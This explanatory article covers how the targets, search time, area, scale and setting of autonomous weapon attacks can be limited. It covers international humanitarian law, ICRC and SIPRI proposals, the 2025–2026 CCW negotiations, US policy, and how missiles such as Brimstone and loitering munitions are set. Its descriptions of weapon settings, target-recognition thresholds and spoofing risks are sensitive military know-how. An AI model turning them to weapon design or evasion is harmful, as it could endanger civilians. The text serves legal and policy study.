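# Limits on the targets, duration, area and setting of autonomous weapon attacks

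## What is an autonomous weapon, and what about its use can be limited?

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors detect heat, shape, sound or radio signals, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target, and the weapon strikes if they match. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces radar-guided guns that work this way back to the early 1980s. Armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few or no civilians, but better sensors and software are widening the choice of targets and places. One way to keep the weapon under human control is to set limits, before anyone activates it, on what it may attack, for how long, over what area, how many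 times and in what surroundings.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons are similar. The US Defense Department describes a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words, and its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues for new limits. United Nations texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that a UN group of government experts adopted a wording in September 2026 that adds identifying a target to selecting and engaging it.

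These definitions don't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts even the landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off, but Sari excludes mines because they react to a trigger without comparing possible targets. A lot of military AI also falls outside the definition. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of software that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself.

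### One attack, from plan to strike

In an invented example, an air force wants to fly transport aircraft over a district covered by enemy air-defence radars. Its intelligence officers know the type of radar, believe there are four, and can draw a box of 20 by 15 kilometres around the district. They don't know where any of the radars is at a given moment, because the crews move them every few hours and switch them on for only minutes at a time. The commander can attack the radars with loitering munitions, which are armed drones that fly over an area looking for a target and destroy themselves when they strike it.

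In a typical planned attack under NATO doctrine, officers locate a particular target, describe it, check that the law allows an attack on it and put it on an approved list. Whoever is about to fire then confirms that the object ahead is the one on the list. Sari describes these stages to show that selecting a target is a long process of narrowing down. With the loitering munition, the staff narrow the choice only to a category, "air-defence radars of this type", and leave the weapon to find one.

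Because the munition cannot interpret the wording of the order, it needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Here, the profile is the frequencies and pulse patterns that this type of radar emits. The profile only approximates the target type, the class of objects that the order allows the munition to attack, so an object can fit one but not the other. A radar of the right type will not match the profile if it is silent, but a decoy transmitter or an unrelated transmitter with similar pulses might.

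Then somebody activates the munition. Activation is the moment after which the weapon can strike without another human decision. It may come later than launch. If the drone flies to the box with its attack function locked, activation happens when that function is unlocked. A drone that found a radar and then waited for an operator's approval would not be autonomous in this sense. Once activated, the munition searches the box, compares each emission it picks up with a library of signatures, and dives when it finds a match. Israel's Harpy, the usual textbook case, works this way and, as Sari notes, needs no further human confirmation.

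At activation, the commander knows the target profile, an area of 300 square kilometres and a period of, say, 90 minutes. She does not know which of the four radars the munition will hit, or when and where it will strike. The radar crews unintentionally determine this when they switch on their radars. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, treats as the core problem that the surroundings trigger the weapon and its user chooses neither the specific target nor the time and place. The report describes a distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision and its result. The longer the search and the larger the area, the less predictable the result tends to be, though the type of weapon and the environment matter too. The signal also doesn't show what is near the radar,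 since a radar in an empty field sends out the same pulses as one beside an occupied farmhouse.

The same air force might instead fire a missile at one radar whose position it has already established. That missile may also home on the radar's emissions, but only to improve its aim, because a person has already picked the target. The difference between the two weapons can lie in their settings rather than their hardware. Sari observes that the missile starts to become an autonomous weapon if the operator widens its search until it may attack any radar of that type within an area. Likewise, a loitering munition should become less autonomous if the operator reduces its box and search time until only one known radar can be inside, because it then has little left to select.

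### What the law requires of the commander

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed conflict is fought, binds the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, not the munition.

Under the rule of distinction, the commander may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Some objects, such as air-defence radars, meet this test by their nature, and others only through their location, purpose or use. The rule also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, or cannot limit the weapon's effects. By the ICRC's reasoning, a commander who activated the munition without finding out what other transmitters in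 the box could set it off would be attacking indiscriminately.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the harm and the advantage are both hard to quantify, and that no fixed ratio connects them. Both can also change once the munition is active. A family may return to the farmhouse. Headquarters may cancel the transport flight twenty minutes into the search, which removes much of the reason for destroying a radar.

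The duty of precautions requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC concludes that a commander may have to use another weapon instead of an autonomous one if the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so spare civilians.

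These rules apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines as any act of violence against the adversary, even a defensive one. The definition leaves open whether the attack begins when the commander activates the munition or only when the munition detects or selects a target, such as a radar. Boulanin and colleagues choose activation, because from then on anything in the box that fits the profile is in direct danger, even if it has not been detected. The ICRC also chooses activation, and it treats each use of force against one target as a separate attack. Eight munitions over the box could then amount to eight attacks, all of which begin before anyone knows their targets. The commander must be satisfied in advance that any strike that could happen in the box during the 90 minutes would be lawful.

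Sari disagrees about verification. He reads the Protocol as requiring verification of the actual object that the weapon is going to engage, and nobody can verify a radar that nobody has found. On his reading, the duty therefore continues after activation, and the machine carries out part of it. The ICRC answers, in effect, that humans must make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation. Sari seems to be right about the individual radar, because approving a category is different from checking an object. But the commander must still think ahead, since a sensor that measures pulses cannot establish whether the farmhouse is empty. His reading may make better recognition more valuable, because a more accurate munition could justify a larger box if recognition on board counts towards verification. If the commander must settle everything beforehand, the box has to stay small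 enough for her to judge.

When assessing proportionality, an attacker may sometimes consider more than the individual strike. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons strike radars as part of a concerted attack on an air-defence system, the attacker may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. That attack must still be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes that are not connected in this way each need their own justification.

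### The five limits

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for binding limits on the autonomous weapons it would not ban outright. The ICRC (2022) listed limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope, scale and situations of use, and it kept the list in its later position paper. Each limit reduces a different part of the commander's uncertainty.

A limit on target type narrows what the munition may strike and reduces doubt about whether the object will be a lawful target at the time of the strike. A military radar will still be military at the end of the 90 minutes, so the commander can judge it in advance. She could not do this if the order allowed strikes on any vehicle with a transmitter on its roof. A narrow target type may also allow a simpler target profile. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that operators are more likely to understand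 what might trigger a weapon if its profile is fixed and relatively simple.

Search time is the period after activation during which the weapon may strike. Limiting it reduces uncertainty about when the strike will come and limits how old the commander's information can be by then. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the box at 06:00 and the weapon is activated at 06:30. With a 90-minute search, the weapon could strike as late as 08:00, when the photographs are two hours old. With a 20-minute search, they would be at most 50 minutes old. The military drawback of the shorter search is that the radar crews may stop transmitting for those 20 minutes.

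The search area is the space within which the weapon may look for and strike targets. Limiting it reduces uncertainty about where the weapon will strike. Suppose the full area covers 300 square kilometres and contains two villages and a main road, while the most likely radar sites lie along a ridge that fits into a rectangle of 5 kilometres by 4. If the staff confine the weapon to that rectangle, it searches only 20 square kilometres, which they can check house by house. However, the weapon then can't strike any radar that its crew has hidden elsewhere.

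Scale means the number of engagements that one weapon, or a group of weapons, may carry out without a new human decision. A single loitering munition can strike only once, so for these weapons the limit matters for the group. If a commander sends eight against four radars and the first four succeed, the other four keep searching for anything else that fits the profile. A cap reduces uncertainty about the total harm and limits how many times the same fault in the profile can recur before a person reviews the results.

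The situation of use is the surroundings in which the weapon operates, above all whether civilians are present. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This limit directly reduces the uncertainty about who is next to the radar, while the other four reduce it only indirectly. The munition can keep to a list of frequencies, a time limit and a boundary, but it has no sensor for detecting civilians. The commander therefore has to know that the ridge is empty or keep people out of it for the duration of the operation, which Boulanin and colleagues mention as an option.

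Besides the five limits, the ICRC asks that, to the maximum extent feasible, a person be able to watch the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, it asks for a mechanism that destroys the weapon or makes it inoperable. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that the weapon's settings alone could be enough in most fighting, because too much changes on the ground. At the 2019 workshop behind their report, the experts disagreed about why such controls are needed. Some saw them as a response to technical shortcomings that engineers might one day overcome, while others held that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted that users should at least control the weapon's settings, the environment and the interaction between operator and machine.

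### In the weapon, in the orders or in the law

Engineers build some limits into the munition, such as its signature library, fuel supply and timer. These can work even if the radio link fails or the commander forgets about the munition. But they cover only what the munition can measure, and an enemy can tamper with the measurements. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (feeding false signals to a system) among the dangers. A false navigation signal could shift the edge of the box without anyone at headquarters noticing.

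The commander sets other limits for the mission, such as confining the attack to the ridge instead of the whole district, to 20 minutes instead of 90, and to four munitions instead of eight. These limits can reflect what the staff learned that morning. Some are programmed into the software before launch. Others remain instructions to people. An order not to launch while the main road is full of cars, for example, depends on how well somebody checks the road.

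Rules apply across missions, whether they come from a treaty, national policy or existing IHL. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to restore a provision from earlier drafts that would restrict use "to military objectives by nature". There is no treaty yet, but The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that countries agreed in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement, with the United States and Russia among the reluctant.

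A rule of this kind does not specify frequencies or coordinates, so officers and engineers have to translate it into settings for the weapon, and some limits can be translated more accurately than others. "No longer than 90 minutes" becomes a timer with almost no loss of meaning. "Military radars only" becomes a library of radar signatures, with errors in borderline cases. "Only where no civilians are present" cannot be turned into an instruction that this munition could carry out, so a person has to judge at 06:30, from the 06:00 photographs, whether there are civilians on the ridge.

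## Who has proposed such limits, and what have states agreed?

In 2019, governments meeting as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) affirmed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use autonomous weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The group acknowledged that states still had to clarify what type and degree of human involvement this required. Proposals to limit targets, time and area are largely attempts to answer that question. States have since written such limits into several drafts and removed some of them, but they have not made any of them binding.

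### The 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC

Boulanin and colleagues made an early and detailed attempt to set out limits on autonomous weapon attacks. They wrote their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC after the two organisations' expert workshop in June 2019. Diplomats were then using many phrases for much the same idea, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement". Boulanin and colleagues chose "human control", partly because it allowed states to discuss what people must do without first agreeing on a definition of the technology.

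The report's case for limits starts from the point that the law requires a commander to make value judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, but a weapon can process only sensor readings, a target profile and the results of its own calculations. Statistical tools can inform the commander's judgement, but Boulanin and colleagues, like many of the experts they cite, don't think the tools can replace it.

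This is harder because planners and engineers choose the profile in advance, based on assumptions about the task and the surroundings. But a house that enemy soldiers occupy stops being a military objective once they leave and no longer use it. The attack is lawful only if the user's assumptions still hold when the weapon strikes.

Simple software does not by itself make the effects of a strike predictable, because they also depend on what is near the target. Weapons that keep learning after activation are even harder to predict, since the user may not know what will trigger them.

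Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control, to use in combination:

- **Control over the weapon's parameters** covers the type of target and the task, limits in time and space, constraints on the weapon's effects, and ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- **Control over the environment** means using the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or keeping them out for the duration of the operation.
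- **Control through human-machine interaction** lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Supervision helps when one of the commander's assumptions turns out to be wrong. Nobody can supervise a munition that has lost its radio link, so its user has to rely more on the settings and on the choice of where to use it.

Together, these controls should give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as the law requires. The report sets no numerical limits on duration or area. It recommends that states build on existing law and practice, and write rules as duties for people rather than as technical fixes, so that the rules remain usable when the technology changes. It also recommends that armed forces consider the same criteria when they develop and buy weapons, and it allows stricter constraints on weapons that target people.

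All this is legal and practical reasoning, informed by a workshop whose participants did not necessarily share the conclusions. It does not show that the controls prevent accidents. Its influence is visible in the diplomatic drafts, which reuse much of its vocabulary.

### What the ICRC asks for

In 2021 the ICRC asked states for new law based on this kind of analysis. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and regulating the rest through the five limits, supervision and timely deactivation.

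Under the recommendation, limits on duration, area and scale serve "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". A search would therefore be too long or too wide if the commander could no longer judge what the weapon might do in that attack. In the 2021 wording, "such as" introduces both the restriction to military objectives by nature and the restriction to places without civilians, so they are only examples of suitable limits. By August 2026, however, the ICRC was calling the restriction to military objectives by nature necessary.

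In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC argues from existing law but also calls for additional prohibitions, above all on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, whether against civilians or against wounded or surrendering combatants. It also expects that police forces, armed groups or criminals could acquire these weapons once they exist.

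The wording the ICRC proposed in August would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It would also ban any weapon whose target profile represents a person. This would remove people entirely from the types of target allowed. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post published on 3 December, the ICRC was still urging states to adopt such a ban after the year's negotiations had ended without one.

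### Drafting the limits in Geneva

The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The GGE nevertheless mentioned limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of operations in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

Later in 2023 the member states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a rolling text, a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, begins with the warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for lawful use. States "should" ensure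 such control by a number of measures, among them:

- limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or fitting it with a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or doing both;
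- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricting its use to "military objects", in order to make harm to civilians less likely.

Four of the ICRC's five limits are recognisable in this list, which omits the limit on the situation of use. The perimeter and the target restriction are meant partly to reduce harm to civilians, but nothing in the list requires civilians to be absent. A commander could comply with a perimeter, a time limit and a cap on engagements in the middle of a town, though the general rules of IHL would still apply.

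The draft also contains no figures, so a limit on duration could be twenty minutes or twenty days. Any restraint the clause imposes comes from its aim, which is that the responsible people can anticipate and control the effects.

The phrase "military objects" is harder to interpret. The ICRC later cited this clause as an earlier version of the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the words "by nature" do not appear in it. The usual legal term is "military objectives", which can include a bridge or a school that soldiers are using. If the drafters meant that, the clause mostly repeated existing law, but it was a substantial new restriction if they meant only objects such as tanks, warships and military radars. Because soldiers are not objects, a literal reading could also have excluded attacks on them.

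The chair presented his revisions to observer states and organisations in an online meeting in January 2026. Acheson (2026) covered that meeting for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Two more drafts followed before the final session, a rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July (UNODA, 2026).

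By July the drafters had removed the target restriction. The ICRC asked states to put it back, with the words "by nature" added. The drafters had probably also removed the defined perimeter, which had been in the same sentence, unless they had merged it into the limit on geographical scope. The ICRC's comments on the July draft do not mention the perimeter, and they refer to control measures (a) to (d), whereas the December text had A to E. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep its remaining detail.

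### The final session and the report of 4 September 2026

On 3 September, the day before the deadline, the chair circulated another revision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records his explanation, which shows why the choice between "shall", "must" and "should" took so much time. He had removed a paragraph that was, in its earlier form, an instruction to states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Limits on search time and area probably caused less of this difficulty. IHL does not spell them out, so a recommendation weakens it less.

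Switzerland called the revised text a possible compromise, but warned that it was already the minimum and that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Austria and Brazil regretted that the paragraph on manufacture and transfer had been removed. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the text. The chair then moved discussion of the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. In another United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate had called these paragraphs the heart of the discussion.

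The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Paragraph 36, which contains the measures for control, is weaker than the December draft. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, gives the fullest comparison of the final report with the rolling text of 5 June. The final report no longer limits how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. The magazine's list of deletions does not include target types, duration or geographical scope, so those three limits appear to have survived. The restriction to military objects had already disappeared by July, and the ICRC's request to restore it seems to have failed.

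The surviving measures would still call for the air force with eight loitering munitions, facing four enemy radars, to choose a target type, a search time and an area, but no longer to decide how many of the eight may strike before somebody reviews the results.

The fate of the clause on mission parameters is less clear. Hankyoreh 21 lists it as deleted. Yet in a United Nations transcript of a meeting held a few hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to a paragraph 36D and said that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised. States may have deleted the clause that evening, or rewritten it so heavily that the magazine counted it as deleted. Whether the clause survived matters for the other limits too, because a 90-minute search time or a boundary around a ridge does little to restrict an attack if the weapon can extend it.

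The control measures appear to use "should", as they did in December. Türkiye listed the paragraphs it understood to say "must" (31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42) and left out 36. It said the list was not exhaustive, so the omission is good evidence but not proof. The report consists of elements for a possible instrument, so even a "must" in it creates no new obligation.

At the September session, states also removed provisions that would have supported the limits. According to Hankyoreh 21, they deleted a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They also dropped the requirement that users be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation, and a provision for reviewing later changes to its targeting functions.

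The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement meant deciding whether a target was lawful and the expected harm acceptable, while control meant the practical ability to carry out that decision, such as by setting the weapon's area, duration and target characteristics. Pakistan and Portugal objected to the new order because "control" without "human" before it might include control by a machine.

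The definition in paragraph 25 also affects which attacks the limits would cover. EJIL: Talk! notes that it depends on what a combination of weapons and other components can do, and warns that this could bring in loosely connected sensors and software. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before adoption the understanding that a weapon remains inside the definition if personnel choose only a category of targets and the weapon finds objects within it. He distinguished this from a specific group that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular military formation. For example, "air-defence radars of this type" is a category, while "the four radars that we located this morning" would presumably be a specific group, so an attack confined to them might fall outside the definition.

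### Does existing law already do the job?

No government in these debates argued that autonomous weapons are outside the law. The dispute is over whether IHL is enough without further limits.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that IHL applied fully and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide its form. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but offered no evidence for this in his statement.

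Other governments objected to specific clauses. When the group discussed the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, the United States called it redundant because another provision already required compliance with international law. Israel thought the ban went too far. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel said the law requires a reasonable effort to use the information available before an attack to assess the expected harm, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the effects of the weapon itself.

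These objections are hard to reconcile. If the clause only repeated the law, keeping it would not have changed any state's obligations, which is roughly why Austria said it could not understand the concern. Israel is right that hindsight is not the legal standard for judging commanders. But the December version of the clause required users to anticipate and limit effects only "as required by IHL", so it seems to have left that standard unchanged.

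States had a similar argument over predictability. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for systems to be predictable. Russia, India and Israel complained that words such as "explainability" and "traceability" had no clear meaning, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham then supplied definitions. Limits on area and time can reduce the range of possible outcomes even if nobody can explain the software's choice of target, but only if the weapon reliably stays within them.

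Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on 4 September but recorded a set of understandings, available in the United Nations transcript, that left the text with very little legal force. Its delegate said that:

- the elements created no new obligations and did not change existing ones;
- provisions with "must" applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, which for Türkiye do not include Additional Protocol I, because it has not joined that treaty;
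- agreeing to the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty;
- references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control;
- the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument on these weapons.

On this reading, Türkiye may consult the surviving limits on targets, time and area as a technical reference, and another government could not accuse it of breaking them.

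Austria, which wants a binding protocol, argued at the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This seems a better argument than the claim that IHL has nothing to offer. Two governments can accept the duty to verify targets and still disagree about whether it continues after activation, as the ICRC and Sari do. One might then in good faith approve a much larger search area than the other. A shared limit would narrow that difference, but a rule written in advance could also prohibit some attacks that would otherwise be lawful, perhaps including some that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative.

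Support for a binding agreement is broad. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These are different commitments, and neither count shows how many governments would accept a particular limit on duration or area.

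### The November 2026 decision

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued in September that the GGE report understated the group's progress but still gave states enough to begin negotiating. When the CCW's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in the third week of November, they had to decide whether to do so.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states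 would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The decision of 21 November gives states two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The deleted phrase would have given supporters of limits on targets, time and area something to cite, because such limits are restrictions. The new mandate neither excludes nor guarantees these limits, and any member can still block them.

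Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could then proceed without Russian or American consent. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments that resisted in Geneva would not have to join.

### The American rule on time and area

The United States has opposed binding international limits, but its own military policy limits time and area. The original 2012 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, required weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A January 2023 revision added geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within these limits, it must end the engagement or get further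 input from an operator before continuing.

The clause is a requirement for design and testing. Developers have to show, partly through realistic tests, that the weapon will behave this way. A loitering munition with a 90-minute search time would have to break off after 90 minutes or request permission to continue. If it had lost its radio link, it could not send the request and would have to stop.

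The directive sets no maximum duration or area. Its clause allows a six-hour search over 300 square kilometres as readily as a 20-minute search over a ridge, provided that the weapon keeps to what the commander intended. Her other legal duties may still rule out the longer search. The December 2025 rolling text also left the figures to the user. The main difference is that the Defense Department can rewrite its directive without asking any other government.

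## How are these limits set in weapons already in service?

The American directive requires a weapon to stop at the limits its commander intended, or to get an operator's input before continuing. Weapons already in service do this by fairly simple means. The user picks targets from a library, draws a boundary, accepts or shortens the weapon's maximum search time, and decides in advance what the weapon does if it finds nothing. Engineers have fixed some of these choices in the design, and the crew makes the others before launch.

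Brimstone is a 50-kilogram British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. Mulholland (2006), a Royal Air Force weapons officer, publicly listed its settings in *The Royal Air Force’s New Precision Strike Weapon*: the expected position of the target, the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, and the attack mode.

A crew that expects tanks near a crossroads 12 kilometres ahead might set the search to start at 9 kilometres and stop at 14, with self-destruction at 15. The missile flies the first 9 kilometres without searching, so it will not attack a vehicle at 7 kilometres. Between 9 and 14 kilometres, its radar covers a strip of ground along the flight path. If nothing in the strip matches the library, the missile destroys itself at 15 kilometres. According to the American research institute CSIS, Brimstone passes the speed of sound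 within seconds of its motor starting. At about that speed, a 5-kilometre strip takes some 15 seconds to search. The distance limit therefore also limits the search time, and the crew's information hardly goes out of date during the search, though it may already be old at launch.

CSIS calls this the "kill box" mode, used for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight. In the direct mode, the pilot designates the target before releasing the missile. A version that entered service in 2008 added a laser seeker, which lets someone mark the target with a laser beam. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *BRIMSTONE* (2023), lists laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance, and a fire-and-forget mode. Brimstone can be an autonomous weapon only in fire-and-forget mode, and only when nobody has chosen the target first.

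The kill box also needs a human check before launch, which no setting can replace. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of several hundred military systems, the operator has to assess whether friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects are in the area and program the missile accordingly. SIPRI found no way for the operator to approve or refuse the strike after launch in this mode, and Mulholland listed a data link only among future improvements.

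MBDA advertises Brimstone for use against fast vehicles, tanks, armoured cars, bunkers and naval vessels. SIPRI reports that when the missile selects targets by itself, it uses high-resolution radar images to target only armoured vehicles and reject buses, cars and buildings. Both accounts can be true if MBDA's list includes anything a person can mark with a laser. A sales brochure lists the targets a weapon can destroy, which may be many more than those it may select by itself. A legal limit on target types would have to refer to the targets the weapon may select.

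The attack mode determines how several missiles are assigned to areas or vehicles. In a point attack, all of them search the same area. In a column attack, three or six missiles each attack a different vehicle, chosen by its position in the column. In an area attack, three to twelve missiles each search a separate area. One decision by a pilot can therefore lead to twelve engagements, because a jet's full load is twelve missiles.

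### From a sensor reading to a strike

Automatic target recognition is software that compares sensor data with stored or learned patterns to decide whether an object is a target. SIPRI dates it to the 1970s. The software first has to pick something out from the background, such as a radar echo stronger than its surroundings, a warm patch in an infrared image or a pulse above the radio noise.

Next the software classifies the object by measuring some of its features and comparing them with the library. SIPRI explains that tank-hunting software often uses shape and height, while missile defences use speed or radio emissions and anti-submarine weapons use sound. The software then scores how well the object fits a stored description. If the score reaches a threshold, the object counts as a target. If several objects reach the threshold, fixed rules determine which one the weapon attacks.

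The threshold matters because targets and other objects overlap in their scores. A tank under camouflage may score low and a lorry with a long load may score high. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the weapon treats an object as a target when *s* ≥ *t*. There are then two error rates:

- the miss rate, which is the probability that *s* < *t* when the object is a target;
- the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when it is something else.

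Raising *t* can only increase misses and reduce false alarms. In an invented trial with 100 tanks and 100 lorries, a threshold of 0.5 might accept 97 tanks and 15 lorries, while a threshold of 0.9 might accept 70 tanks and one lorry. The stricter setting spares 14 lorries but lets 27 more tanks escape. The weapon cannot calculate which setting is better, because that depends on how much military value somebody is willing to give up to spare a lorry. At the stricter setting, the weapon applies an order to attack "tanks only" by accepting anything that scores at least 0.9 as a tank. The number of false alarms to expect in a whole attack also depends on how many objects the weapon examines, and therefore on the size of the area and the length of the search.

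Better sensors can reduce both errors at once by widening the gap between the scores for tanks and lorries. Bad weather and cluttered backgrounds narrow it. SIPRI cites a 2011 technical review which found that recognition was reliable in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. A threshold chosen on a desert test range may therefore be too low for an orchard or a village, even with the same library and order.

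Test results often cover only half of this trade-off. Mulholland reported that 21 of 22 Brimstones hit in the RAF's 2005 trials. That accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the missile would attack a bus. To find out, testers would have to put buses and lorries in the search area, some without any tank nearby, and count the attacks.

A test of BONUS does give both figures. BONUS is an artillery shell that releases two small munitions, which look for armoured vehicles as they fall. In the company slides *155 BONUS* (2002), the developers compared test firings with their simulation for 25 munitions, all with targets inside the search area. They had predicted 18 target detections, 4 false alarms and 3 self-destructs. The firings produced 19 detections and 3 false alarms. The predicted figures add up to 25, so each munition apparently had only one of these outcomes, and the remaining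 3 in the firings presumably self-destructed.

So about one in seven of the 22 munitions that found something to attack found the wrong thing, while three others missed a target. On a test range, a false alarm probably means a shot into the ground. The sample is also small, and 3 false alarms in 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The makers have since had more than twenty years to improve the munition. The close match with the simulation is encouraging because it suggests that the developers understood how often their weapon would err. But the simulation relies on data about the weather, the targets and the infrared background, so its predictions are most reliable for places similar to those the developers have measured.

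### A radio signal or a learned picture

A target profile can be a short list of numbers or can be learned from thousands of photographs, and the difference affects how well a commander can predict what will trigger the weapon.

Watts and Bode (2023) report in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* that users of the radar-hunting Harpy give it a list of radio frequencies beforehand. This is one of the simpler kinds of limit. A staff officer can read the list and check which known transmitters in the area use those frequencies, although this check will miss unknown transmitters and deliberate decoys.

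Some missiles recognise targets from images without using machine learning. SIPRI reports that operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and that the missile compares its infrared images with these models to determine a ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, put the chance of accidentally hitting a civilian ship at close to zero. It has an obvious interest in saying so, although a ship on open water is relatively easy to pick out because it is large and little around it could be mistaken for it.

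With learned recognition, engineers train a neural network on labelled images until its outputs match the labels, without writing a rule such as "a turret above a hull of a certain height". The network may learn to recognise the turret, or the muddy field in which most of the photographed tanks stood. Engineers can estimate its error rates by testing it, but they cannot list every object it would classify as a tank. SIPRI identified the need for training images of the target under many conditions as a major obstacle, partly because armed forces keep such data secret. It also warned that a network may behave unexpectedly when the input differs a lot from its training data.

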